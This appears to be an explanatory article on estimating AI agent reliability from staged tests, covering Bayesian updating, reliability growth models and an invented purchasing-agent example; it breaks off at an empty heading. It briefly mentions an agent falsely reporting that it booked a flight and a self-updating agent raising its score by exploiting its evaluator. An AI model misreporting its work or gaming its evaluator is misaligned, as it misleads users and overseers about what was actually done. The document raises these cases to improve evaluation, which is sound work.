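# Combining evidence from staged AI system tests into one reliability estimate

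## What staged tests measure and what a reliability claim says

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, looking up information, calling other software and deciding what to do next based on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process orders. They usually test an agent in stages before putting it into service, starting with single parts, then the assembled program, then a trial on real work. Each stage produces counts of successes and failures, and whoever approves the agent wants to combine them into one estimate of how often it will fail in service. Reliability engineering, the discipline used to certify aircraft controls and reactor protection systems, has methods for producing such estimates, most of which are older than language models. How well these methods apply to agents depends first on what the tests at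 each stage measured.

### The stages and their records

Testers can examine the model, the agent or the deployed system. The model is the language model alone. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the software loop that feeds results back to it. The deployed system adds other agents and the people who use and supervise them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) use this division in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a study of military test practice.

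A component test exercises one part alone. For a retrieval step, which fetches records for the model to read, the tester supplies a query and checks whether the right record came back. Such tests are cheap, and a team can run hundreds. An integrated test gives the assembled agent a complete task. (Terminology varies: *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts unit and integration tests together as tests of components in isolation, and its "end-to-end test" is the integrated test.)

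Integrated tests produce a more detailed record. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls one attempt at a task a trial, the full log of the attempt a transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, an agent may end its transcript by reporting that it booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also points out that a trial tests the model and the surrounding software together. A success rate therefore applies to that combination, and if either part changes, the old rate no longer describes the system in use.

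Transcripts are useful when a count looks odd. Analysts at Britain's AI Security Institute note that bugs in a test environment sometimes stop an agent from solving a task, so the pass rate understates what the agent can do. A transcript can also help the tester trace a failure back to the part where it started, which a failure count alone cannot do.

Agents usually begin real work with safeguards in place. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports interviews describing agents that write bug reports for engineers without touching the live system, agents whose changes must pass rule-based checks in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the working environment), and agents that serve only the company's own employees. These precautions are sensible, but they make a pilot's counts of successes and failures ambiguous. If a reviewer corrects a bad order before it goes out, the agent has failed,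 but the agent and reviewer together have not. *READY or Not* (2026), an evaluation framework for business agents, treats the agent and its human overseers as one system, selects the cheapest form of oversight that meets a reliability target, and then checks that choice on held-out cases. Counting the agent's results alone is just as legitimate, but a tester can combine counts from different stages only if every stage uses the same convention.

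There is no settled standard for what staged tests should measure or what a reliability claim should say. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents have fewer established technical practices for testing and deployment than for other stages of their life cycle.

### Failure, demand and profile

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure, for a stated kind of use and a stated period or number of demands. A demand is one complete request to the system, such as one purchase order to process. For a machine that runs continuously, engineers tend to measure failures per hour. For an agent that handles requests, the natural measure is the failure probability per demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand from its real use.

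"Randomly chosen" presupposes a mix to choose from. That mix is the operational profile, a list of the kinds of demand that the system meets in use, with the share of each. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, carries this vocabulary over from conventional software and writes the connection as a sum. With P(x) for the share of demand x and F(x) for the chance that the system fails on it, the failure probability per demand is

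p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

For a conventional program that starts fresh on every demand, F(x) is either 0 or 1. An agent may handle a request once and fail on the identical request later, so its F(x) can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Two customers running the same software share the same F, but if they send it different work, their P differs, so they can experience quite different reliability.

If demands are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of completing n of them without failure is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on 2% of demands has a 36% chance of completing 50 in a row. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define reliability for language models in this way in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They state that every task must be an independent draw from the profile, in a fresh session, and they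 exclude agents that carry memory from one task into the next. Applying the formula to such an agent is an approximation that should be defended.

Testers must also decide what counts as a failure and how to recognise one. Engineers call the procedure for recognising failures the oracle, and it can make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. When an answer key has that many errors, the failure count depends on them as much as on the agent's performance.

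A failure mode is a distinct way of failing with its own cause, such as ordering from an outdated price list or entering an amount in the wrong currency. The number of modes is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each surface on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2.

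Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, and it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing samples demands as they will occur in service to estimate how often the system fails. Several programmes mix the two. ARIA, an evaluation programme of the US standards agency NIST, combines model testing, adversarial "red-teaming" and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A red team that breaks a system on 30 of 100 attempts learns a good deal about its weak points but almost nothing about its failure probability per demand. Debug results can be used in a reliability estimate only if the tester knows how heavily the tests oversample difficult cases and reweights the results accordingly.

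A system's reliability also depends on how its components are arranged. A series system works only if every component works. If two components each fail independently on 10% of demands, the series fails on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. A redundant system can still work when some of its components fail. If three components with the same independent 10% failure rate answer the same question and a majority vote decides, two or more fail together on 2.8% of demands. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes the caution that the vote itself runs on software that can fail. The system cannot fail less often than the step that counts the votes, however good the voters are.

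### Why a benchmark average is not a reliability figure

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, and its main result is usually the average share of tasks solved. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the average share of those tasks the system failed, which is not necessarily its probability of failing on other tasks.

The task mix is the most obvious obstacle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two reading-comprehension sets, and Zhao reports scores of 90.9% and 55.2%. A user whose tasks resemble the easier set 90% of the time and the harder set 10% of the time would see failures on about 13% of demands. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 41%. The plain average of the two scores is right for a user whose work splits evenly between them, but there is no reason to assume that any user's work does.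 Many benchmark designers also choose tasks for difficulty, which helps to rank models but makes the average less representative of ordinary use.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether they differ in generalized accuracy. A reliability claim is about future demands, so it needs at least the wider margin, and even that covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

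Repetition can make a sample look larger than it is. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models on reading hazard statements from chemical records. They submitted each of nine substances ten times to each model, for 270 calls in all. Ten runs on acetone show how erratic a model is on that substance but little about how it would do on one outside the nine. The team puts the effective sample size somewhere between 9, the number of substances, and 267, the number of calls that didn't crash. They acknowledge that their uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow because they treat every call as independent.

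An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose one agent solves three quarters of its tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another has a 75% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 75%. If each agent attempts the same randomly chosen task three times, the first succeeds every time with probability 75%, and the second with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. If each attempts three independently drawn tasks instead, the probability is about 42% for both. Which probability matters depends on whether users repeat tasks, and the average doesn't include that information.

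Rabanser and colleagues built twelve metrics to measure what averages miss. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on a general assistant test, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness and calibration, and deliberately leaves out the success rate. An agent that fails a task on every run gets the maximum score for outcome consistency on that task. The score describes how an agent behaves, but it is not a failure probability per demand, and neither can be converted into the other.

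### Updating an estimate with test counts

Most methods for combining test results build on one calculation. Let p be the unknown probability of failure per demand. Before looking at the test results, the assessor uses a probability distribution, the prior, to describe how plausible each value of p seems. The assessor then updates the prior with the results to get the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is given the data.

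For a probability, the convenient choice of prior is the Beta distribution. It has two settings, a and b, and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1), with mean a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is flat: every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Now run n independent tests and observe f failures. For any given p, the probability of that result is proportional to p^f · (1−p)^(n−f). Bayes' rule tells the assessor to multiply the two expressions, and the exponents simply add:

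p^(a+f−1) · (1−p)^(b+n−f−1)

If the prior for the failure probability is Beta(a, b) and the system fails f of n independent tests, the posterior is Beta(a + f, b + n − f). The update adds the observed failures to a and the successes to b, so the assessor can treat a and b as failures and successes credited to the system before testing.

Suppose a system fails twice in 50 tests and the prior is flat. The posterior is Beta(3, 49), with mean 3/52, or 5.8%. This is higher than the raw failure rate of 4% because the flat prior gives weight to even very high failure probabilities. A 95% credible interval contains p with 95% posterior probability. Cutting off 2.5% of the posterior at each end gives a wide interval, from 1.2% to 13.5%.

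A confidence bound uses no prior. It comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole study, gives a bound on the safe side of the true value in a stated share of cases. For two failures in 50 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is 12.1%, and the matching lower confidence bound on reliability for a single demand is 87.9%. The corresponding one-sided credible bound, from the flat prior, is 11.8%. The two upper bounds are close here but can differ widely under a more informative prior. Even when they are close, they differ in meaning, because the credible bound is a statement about p given this prior and these data.

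Approval rules usually use confidence bounds. In an invented example from Zhao, a version of a customer-support system is accepted only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. A system with two serious failures in 50 conversations would miss that threshold by a wide margin. Even a system with no failures needs enough tests to meet it.

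Under the Beta(3, 49) posterior, the same system has a 58% chance of getting through its next ten demands without a failure. This is the average of (1 − p)^10 over the posterior. Using only the mean failure probability of 5.8% ignores the uncertainty about p and gives 55%, which is slightly pessimistic in this case.

The update is attractive for staged testing because counts accumulate. The posterior from one batch of tests can serve as the prior for the next, and the result is the same as if all the tests had come in a single batch. This is correct when both batches measure the same p, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether they do.

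### The purchasing agent

The following example, including its counts, is invented to illustrate the difficulty. A company builds an agent that processes purchase requests from its staff. The agent has three parts in series: retrieval finds the supplier's record and the purchasing rules, planning decides what to order and from whom, and tool use enters the order in the company's software. Each purchase request is one demand. The agent fails if its actions differ from what the request and the rules require.

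| Stage | Under test | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Retrieval | 400 | 4 |
| Component tests | Planning | 400 | 8 |
| Component tests | Tool use | 400 | 12 |
| Sandbox runs | Assembled agent | 60 | 9 |
| Pilot runs on real requests | Assembled agent | 20 | 4 |

Dividing the 37 failures by the 1,280 tests gives a percentage that is not the failure probability of anything specific. An assessor has to make three separate inferences to get from this table to a single reliability estimate for the agent in service.

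Most of the tests in the table cover parts of the system, and whether their results extend to complete purchase requests depends on how the parts fail together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, even though each component may have met its own requirements.

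Combining staged tests also means inferring the current version's reliability from results on earlier versions and phases. Developers usually change an agent between the sandbox and the pilot to fix the failures they found. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in service, and that a change to a prompt, a tool or a model requires retesting whatever it affects. Following that rule strictly would discard much of the evidence at every update, so the practical problem is deciding how much weight the older results still deserve.

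A reliability claim also involves an inference from test conditions to use. People wrote the sandbox requests and chose which real requests went into the pilot. If they favoured short orders from familiar suppliers, the counts come from a different mix of requests than the finished system will receive.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agents and describes closely related mismatches between classical testing and agents in decomposition, time and environment. Only 14 of the papers deal mainly with whether results stay valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that an assessor will find less research to rely on when reusing old evidence.

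Engineers set out such inferences in a standard form called an assurance case. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), an international standard since replaced by a 2022 edition, describes it as a top-level claim about a system, the evidence, the explicit assumptions and a structured argument that connects them. For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that the current version fails on at most a stated percentage of the requests this company's staff submit, at 95% confidence. The table is the evidence. The argument has to justify the three inferences, and Richard and colleagues consider it the weakest element for agents. A test plan can prepare for this by listing which likely failures each test may miss, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. For the retrieval tests, the plan might note that they use only current supplier records, so they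 could never have caught the agent ordering from an old one.

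## Reliability growth models: estimating reliability while faults are being fixed

When a test exposes a fault, developers usually fix it, so the failure count then describes an earlier version of the system. Engineers testing aircraft parts and weapons in the 1960s had the same problem. Test hours were expensive, and the engineers did not want to discard the record after every design change. They developed reliability growth models, which are statistical models of how the failure rate changes as people find and fix faults. An analyst can use these models to estimate the latest version's failure rate from the whole record, including the failures of earlier versions. However, the models assume that improvement follows a particular pattern, and it is doubtful whether AI agents improve in that way.

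### The test, analyse and fix cycle

The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), a chapter in a study of defence testing, describes the routine behind these models. Testers run the system until it fails. Engineers trace the failure to its root cause and change the design, then testers run the system again to check that the change removed the failure mode without creating a new one. Reliability rises in steps, and the early steps tend to be the largest, because a failure mode that occurs often will probably turn up early, and removing it helps more than removing a rare one.

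How an analyst should treat the data depends on when faults are fixed. *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a US Department of Defense handbook for weapons programmes, distinguishes tracking from projection. If engineers fix faults during the test, the failure rate falls as the test goes on, and the analyst can track it with a fitted curve. Projection is needed when they save the fixes for the end, because the system then stays the same throughout the test and afterwards improves in a jump that no test has yet measured. Agent developers fix faults in both ways. They may correct a prompt within the hour and leave other failures for the next round of training.

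Both tasks concern the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment. The unit can be an hour, a mile or a demand.

### The power-law model

In 1964 J.T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, examined failure records from jet engines, aircraft generators and hydro-mechanical devices. He divided the number of failures so far by the test time so far. When he plotted this cumulative failure rate against test time, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line (Hall, 2008, *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*).

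A straight line on such axes is a power law. With t for cumulative test time, the expected number of failures up to t is

λt^β

and the failure intensity at t is the slope of that curve:

λβt^(β−1)

The parameter λ sets the scale. The failure rate falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for 1 − β in industrial improvement programmes.

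Duane had a line but no theory of the scatter around it. In 1974 Larry Crow supplied one by treating the failures as a Poisson process with a changing rate, which means that the counts in separate stretches of time are independent and each follows a Poisson distribution. The US Army's analysis agency, AMSAA, popularised the result, so engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model. Suppose a test ends at time T after n failures at times t_1 to t_n. The parameter values that make those failures most probable are

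β = n / Σ ln(T/t_i)  and  λ = n / T^β

The formula for β follows from the model, under which ln(T/t_i) averages 1/β. The observed average therefore estimates 1/β. Failures early in the test have large values of ln(T/t_i), which lower the estimate of β.

In an invented example, an agent runs for 1,000 task-hours while its developers fix faults as they appear. It fails at 10, 40, 100, 200, 350, 550 and 800 hours. The natural logarithms of 1,000 divided by each failure time are 4.61, 3.22, 2.30, 1.61, 1.05, 0.60 and 0.22. They add up to 13.61, so β is 7/13.61, or about 0.51, and λ is about 0.20. At the end of the test, the formula for the intensity reduces to βn/T, which is 0.0036 failures an hour. The current mean time between failures is the reciprocal, about 278 hours. Dividing 1,000 hours by seven failures gives only 143 hours, because that average includes the period before most of the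 fixes. The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015), another chapter of the same study, calls the mean time between failures a misleading measure when the underlying rate is changing.

The evidence that this agent improved is fairly good. If the failure rate were constant, seven failures would be this concentrated at the start only about 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The estimate of β is biased in small samples, and NIST corrects it by replacing n with n − 1, which raises the estimated current mean time between failures to 324 hours. The approximate 80% confidence interval is 140 to 642 hours. Its lower end, which is also a 90% lower confidence bound, is slightly below the plain average of 143 hours. The model still helps, because assuming a constant failure rate would give a 90% lower bound of only 85 hours.

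An extra early failure can raise the formula's estimate of current reliability, which should worry anyone who uses it to approve a system. If the agent had also failed at hour 1, the total would be eight failures instead of seven, but β would drop to 0.39 and the uncorrected estimate of the current mean time between failures would rise from 278 to 321 hours. Under the power law, a worse start implies faster improvement. This is reasonable if the early failures led to fixes, but the apparent improvement is an artefact if they came from a bad configuration file that somebody replaced on the first morning.

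The curve is also smooth, although real improvement is uneven. The National Research Council objects that under the power law, reliability increases continuously throughout testing, even when nobody changes the design. The Department of Defense restricts its tracking model to a single test phase and warns that the model will not fit data with large jumps. Small samples can hide such a jump. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft has 49 failures in 100 flight hours, with 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 in successive 20-hour blocks. The power law passes the standard test of fit, but the data look just as much like a single drop in the failure rate after hour 40, from about 0.73 failures an hour to 0.33.

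For systems that handle separate demands, Crow published a version in 1983 that counts trials instead of hours. The purchasing agent from the previous section shows how little it can do with a short record. The assembled agent failed 9 of 60 sandbox runs and then 4 of 20 pilot runs, or 13 of 80 in all. A power law through those two cumulative counts has β = 1.28, the mark of a system that is deteriorating. But two parameters will fit two points exactly whatever the points are, so nothing remains to test the curve against. An agent with an unchanging failure probability of 15% would fail at least four of 20 runs about 35% of the time. (The pilot requests may also have been harder, a problem for the next section.)

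### A finite stock of faults

Under the power law the failure intensity keeps falling but there is no last fault. The Goel-Okumoto model, a standard one for conventional software, starts from the opposite idea. The program contains a limited number of faults, a on average. Each has the same chance b per hour of causing a failure, and programmers remove it as soon as it does. The expected number of failures by time t is

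a(1 − e^(−bt))

and the intensity is abe^(−bt), which is b times the expected number of faults still in the program. As the stock runs down, the failure rate falls exponentially towards zero.

Fitting this model to the same seven failures gives an estimate of about 7.5 faults in total, so the developers have about half a fault left to find.

| Model fitted to the seven failures | Mean time between failures at 1,000 hours | Failures expected in the next 1,000 hours |
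|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 143 hours | 7.0 |
| Power law | 278 hours | 3.0 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 784 hours | 0.4 |

The estimates from the two growth models differ by a factor of almost three, and the forecasts by a factor of seven. The data don't help us choose between the models, because the seven failure times are only about 5% more probable under the fitted power law than under the fitted Goel-Okumoto model. The 784-hour figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that faults are few and equally easy to find.

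That assumption is often false. In Edward Adams's IBM data, described in the previous section, some faults surfaced a thousand times more often than others. When rates differ that much, testing removes the frequent faults first and leaves many rare ones, so the failure rate falls more slowly than the exponential curve. It is also unclear what a stock of faults would mean for a language model. A programmer can find the line of code that mishandles a date, but a model's tendency to misread ambiguous delivery instructions has no single location and may show up on one run but not the next.

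### Projection: crediting fixes that no test has checked

When developers have fixed most of the failure modes found in a test but have not yet rerun the system, they usually account for the fixes with a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of its failure mode. A factor of 0.8 means that the mode will occur one fifth as often as before. Hall describes 0.80 as a common average in projections and notes that the factors usually come from expert judgement.

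The Crow-AMSAA projection model divides failure modes into those that the developers will leave alone, such as ones too expensive to fix, and those that they will fix if a test reveals them. Let N_A be the number of failures from the modes left alone. For each fixable mode i seen in the test, let N_i be its failures and d_i its fix effectiveness factor. After a test of length T, the projected failure intensity is

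(1/T) · [N_A + Σ (1 − d_i) · N_i] + d̄ · h(T)

The bracket gives the number of failures the developers would expect if they repeated the test and took their fixes at face value. In the last term, d̄ is the average fix effectiveness and h(T) is the rate at which new fixable modes are appearing when the test ends. The analyst estimates h(T) by fitting a power law to the times when each mode first appeared.

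The last term is needed because the bracket alone underestimates the failure rate. The total count of fixable failures, divided by T, estimates the combined rate of all the fixable modes, including those that have not yet appeared. Discounting the whole count for repairs therefore also discounts the unseen modes, which nobody has repaired, and the last term adds that amount back.

The Department of Defense works through a simulated 400-hour test with 42 failures. Ten come from modes that will stay, and 32 come from 16 fixable modes with an average fix effectiveness of 0.72. Before any fixes, the mean time between failures is 9.5 hours. Discounting the fixed modes brings the expected failures in another 400 hours down to 17.82, for a mean time of 22.45 hours. New modes were still appearing at about 0.032 an hour, however, and including them cuts the projection to 14.81 hours. More than half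 of the apparent gain disappears. (A later section takes up other ways of estimating undiscovered failure modes from counts.)

Suppose the purchasing agent's developers trace all nine sandbox failures, fix the causes and assume each fix prevents 80% of the failures from its cause. If they ignore failure modes they haven't seen, the same arithmetic gives a projected failure probability of 0.2 × 15%, or 3%. An agent that fails on 3% of requests would fail four or more of 20 pilot runs about 0.3% of the time. The pilot had four failures, so the projection is almost certainly wrong for the requests in the pilot. The developers can't determine from the counts alone whether the fixes were weak, new failure modes appeared or the requests were harder.

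Fix effectiveness factors are easy to inflate, and the final estimate depends heavily on them. The National Research Council concludes that because these factors are subjective, any claim to have met a requirement by projection alone has limited credibility. It suggests confirming large claimed gains with further tests. It also cites simulation studies in which two older schemes for discounting past failures produced reliability estimates that were strongly biased upwards, especially when the true improvement was modest.

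The handbook's projection models assume that fixes add no new failure modes. Hall reports that, in a radar upgrade for the AWACS surveillance aircraft, a projection model by Clark generally predicted the system's reliability well, except where software modifications had introduced new failure modes that the analysis had not accounted for.

### What the National Research Council concluded

The 2015 study assesses the models separately for each of their three uses in American defence programmes. It is more critical of the uses that require more prediction about a particular system's future.

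Before development starts, managers use growth curves to decide how many hours of testing to pay for. The National Research Council considers this reasonable if the assumed growth rate is plausible, since little else is known at that point. It recommends taking that rate from similar systems that have already been through development and operational testing.

During development, analysts use the models to combine the results of several tests into an estimate of current reliability. The panel accepts this too, if the analyst checks the assumptions. But it suspects that the models often only fit curves, and doubts that they would then beat ordinary regression or time-series methods.

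The panel does not support using the models to predict when a system will reach its target, or how reliable it will be on a given date, without comprehensive validation. It expects such validation would regularly show that the models cannot predict reliability "past the very near future". The table above illustrates why. The two growth models fit the first 1,000 hours equally well, but their predictions for the next 1,000 differ by a factor of seven.

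These judgements reflect two broader complaints. First, test time is often a poor predictor of reliability, because running a system doesn't fix its faults. An agent can run unattended for a month without a single repair. Second, the models generally leave out test conditions. If engineers fix the faults that show up in the cold and then test in the heat, measured reliability may fall even though the system has fewer faults.

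The panel does see value in growth curves as a warning. It describes programmes in which the first test produced more failures than the plan allowed for the entire development period, and others in which reliability stalled well below the target while new failure modes kept appearing. The manager of an agent project can watch for the second pattern without fitting a curve, by checking whether each week of testing finds fewer new kinds of failure than the week before.

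### Driverless cars and a retrained classifier

The best-documented applications of growth models to AI come from driverless cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, which occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because its software fails or the safety driver decides to take over. The companies also report mileage, so analysts can calculate disengagements per mile.

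In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues analysed two years of these reports, from December 2017 to November 2019, for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. The journal version appeared in 2022 with Min as first author. The team modelled disengagements as a Poisson process whose intensity is the miles driven multiplied by a rate that changes over time. They tried three formulas from software reliability for that rate. One, the Weibull curve, includes the Goel-Okumoto model as a special case. They also fitted a flexible curve with no fixed formula as a check on the others.

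The estimated number of disengagements per 1,000 miles fell at three of the four companies. Waymo's fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05, and Cruise's from 0.2 to about 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to about 0.1, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, and none of the three formulas fit its data well. No single formula was best for all four companies.

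Hong and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated fleets. With few vehicles, their check usually accepted the conventional formula even when it was somewhat wrong. When the formula was badly wrong, adding vehicles hardly reduced its error. For an agent team with a dozen failures, a test that does not reject the growth curve is therefore weak evidence that the curve is right.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements more simply. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and fitted a constant monthly percentage change in the rate per mile. The slope in the table is the monthly change in the natural logarithm of that rate, so Cruise's −0.072 means a fall of about 7% a month.

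| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Standard error | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | 1.12 |

The dispersion figure in the last column compares the scatter in monthly counts with that of a Poisson process, whose variance equals its mean. Waymo's value of 2.03 means that the variance was about twice what a Poisson process would produce. This overdispersion makes the usual standard errors too small. Multiplying them by the square root of the dispersion corrects this and raises Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. Its slope, which had looked weakly negative, is then no longer distinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues recommend that someone in Waymo's position keep monitoring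 and not report progress. Cruise and Pony AI show clear declines even after the correction.

The two analyses estimate similar declines, since a monthly slope of −0.021 adds up to a fall of about 40% over two years, close to the halving in the earlier fit. They differ mainly in how uncertain those estimates are. Overdispersion seems likely to be normal for agents, because a bad update or a changed supplier website can cause a cluster of failures in one week. A growth model that treats those failures as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

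These are old data from test fleets with a person in the driver's seat, and disengagements are only a rough measure of danger. Pan and colleagues point out that they miss hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over. The disengagement rate could also fall because safety drivers became more relaxed about intervening. Similarly, in an agent pilot where reviewers correct bad orders, fewer corrections may mean a better agent or less attentive reviewers.

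Faddi and colleagues (2025) studied retraining more directly in a laboratory experiment, *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience*. According to Pan and colleagues, the team trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and attacked it with images altered by deliberately chosen noise. They counted a misclassification on an altered batch as a failure. The team recorded failures and accuracy as they retrained the classifier, then fitted software growth models that included the learning rate, the mix of attacks and the strength of the noise. Adding these variables improved the models' fit to the discovered defects. Accuracy could fall and later recover during retraining, which a standard growth curve cannot represent because it only improves, so the team added a separate model of loss and recovery. The test was narrow, with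 one kind of attack surface and no tools or memory.

### Does a model update count as a repair?

Reliability growth models were designed for local repairs, such as replacing a cracked bracket with a thicker one and leaving the rest of the aircraft unchanged. According to the National Research Council, the models generally assume that only the design improvements change between tests. This assumption justifies carrying over evidence about all the other failure modes.

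If the purchasing agent enters amounts in the wrong currency because a form field has a misleading label, the developers can correct the label and reasonably expect little else to change. Adding a line to the prompt can have wider effects, because the language model reads the whole prompt on every request. Retraining the model changes the numerical weights it uses for every task, and switching to another model replaces them all. After either change, the developers can't assume that a failure mode with a 1% rate last week still has that rate.

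Retraining may also fix more or less than the developers expect. Suppose they train the purchasing agent's model on the nine sandbox requests that failed and similar ones. The agent might learn to handle requests of that form but still make the same mistakes when a buyer words an order differently. The fix would then have a high effectiveness factor for the cases that prompted it but a low one for others. Alternatively, the training might teach the model to check every order against the purchasing rules, which would also prevent failures that testing has not yet revealed. A calculation that credits fixes one failure mode at a time would leave out that benefit.

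A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. After an update, the purchasing agent might pick the wrong supplier less often but fail more often to mention that a supplier's record was missing. A single growth curve for all failures could show an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on how often each situation arises, but it would not show that one failure mode had become more common.

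Checking whether a fix worked is also harder for an AI agent than for conventional code. When conventional code passes a case it used to fail, the fault is gone, at least for that case. But an agent that fails on a request half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single retest even if nobody has changed anything. The developers have to rerun the case many times before and after the fix, and even then they learn only about that case. To find out whether the agent has become more reliable for its users, they also need to test it on requests that played no part in the repair.

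Pan and colleagues respond to these objections by treating retraining, policy changes and tighter permissions as versioned repairs. Developers record exactly what changed, test the new configuration, and compare failure rates per unit of exposure before and after the change. They can then measure reliability growth at each update instead of assuming it follows a curve. The National Research Council suggests a similar approach for development tests, using a model in which the failure rate is constant between design changes and steps up or down at each one.

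In the seven-failure example, suppose the company had replaced the agent's language model at hour 400 and made no other changes. The old version failed five times in 400 hours and the new one twice in 600, so the mean time between failures went from 80 hours to 300. The new version's 600 hours alone give a 90% lower confidence bound of 113 hours, compared with 140 from the power law. This bound is modestly lower, but it doesn't assume smooth growth. The evidence of improvement is also weaker. If the two versions had the same failure rate, two or fewer of the seven failures would fall in the last 600 hours about 10% of the time.

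At failure rates like the purchasing agent's, a convincing comparison takes more runs than most teams plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure probability from 15% to 7.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 280 independent runs of each version, but it had 60 in the sandbox. A team that updates its agent every week will rarely get that many, so it will be under pressure to go back to a growth curve and use data from older versions. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) advises against using a tracking curve to assess the latest configuration or to extrapolate if the curve fits badly because the configuration changed during the test.

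Borrowing from earlier stages is more defensible when the analyst models the fixes explicitly. McLaren's *A method for reliability growth analysis combined over multiple stages* combines failure data from successive test stages with the corrective actions taken after each, and finds that the resulting estimate has a smaller average squared error than the standard single-stage estimate. The analyst still has to know which failure modes each fix affected. Developers can probably identify them for a corrected form field or a repaired search index, but they can't for a new language model. In that case, it is sensible to start a new curve at zero and treat the old results as, at most, prior information of uncertain relevance.

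### The records that are missing for agents

The driverless-car studies were possible because a regulator made companies report both failures and miles driven. Pan and colleagues find no comparable source for AI agents. The public repository that supplied the car data has no records of language-model agents. AI incident registries collect reports of failures but not the number of successful tasks, so analysts can't calculate failure rates from them. Benchmarks include the total number of tasks, but the tasks are simulated and researchers often plant the faults.

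Pan and colleagues want a field log that links every failure to the amount of use and the exact configuration at the time, including the versions of the model and tools, the contents of memory and the permissions in force. Use could be measured in task-hours or tool calls. The log should also record each failure's severity and the developers' response. With such data, analysts could fit growth models to agents in service and find out whether the curves describe them at all.

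The need is greater for agents that modify themselves by storing what they learn from experience. Pan and colleagues propose treating each lasting change as another versioned repair with its own independent test, and having a person confirm the consequential ones. They warn that a higher score after a self-update may come from exploiting the evaluator, and that the update may have damaged the agent's earlier abilities.

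A company can keep its own records without waiting for a public repository. For the purchasing agent, it would be enough to start by logging each request's date, the version of each part, the type of order, whether a reviewer stepped in, and whether the final order was right. The earlier table of counts lacks most of this information. It gives nine sandbox failures in 60 runs, but not when they occurred or whether the developers changed anything during the test, so nobody can tell whether the agent was improving.

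## Carrying results from one test phase into the next

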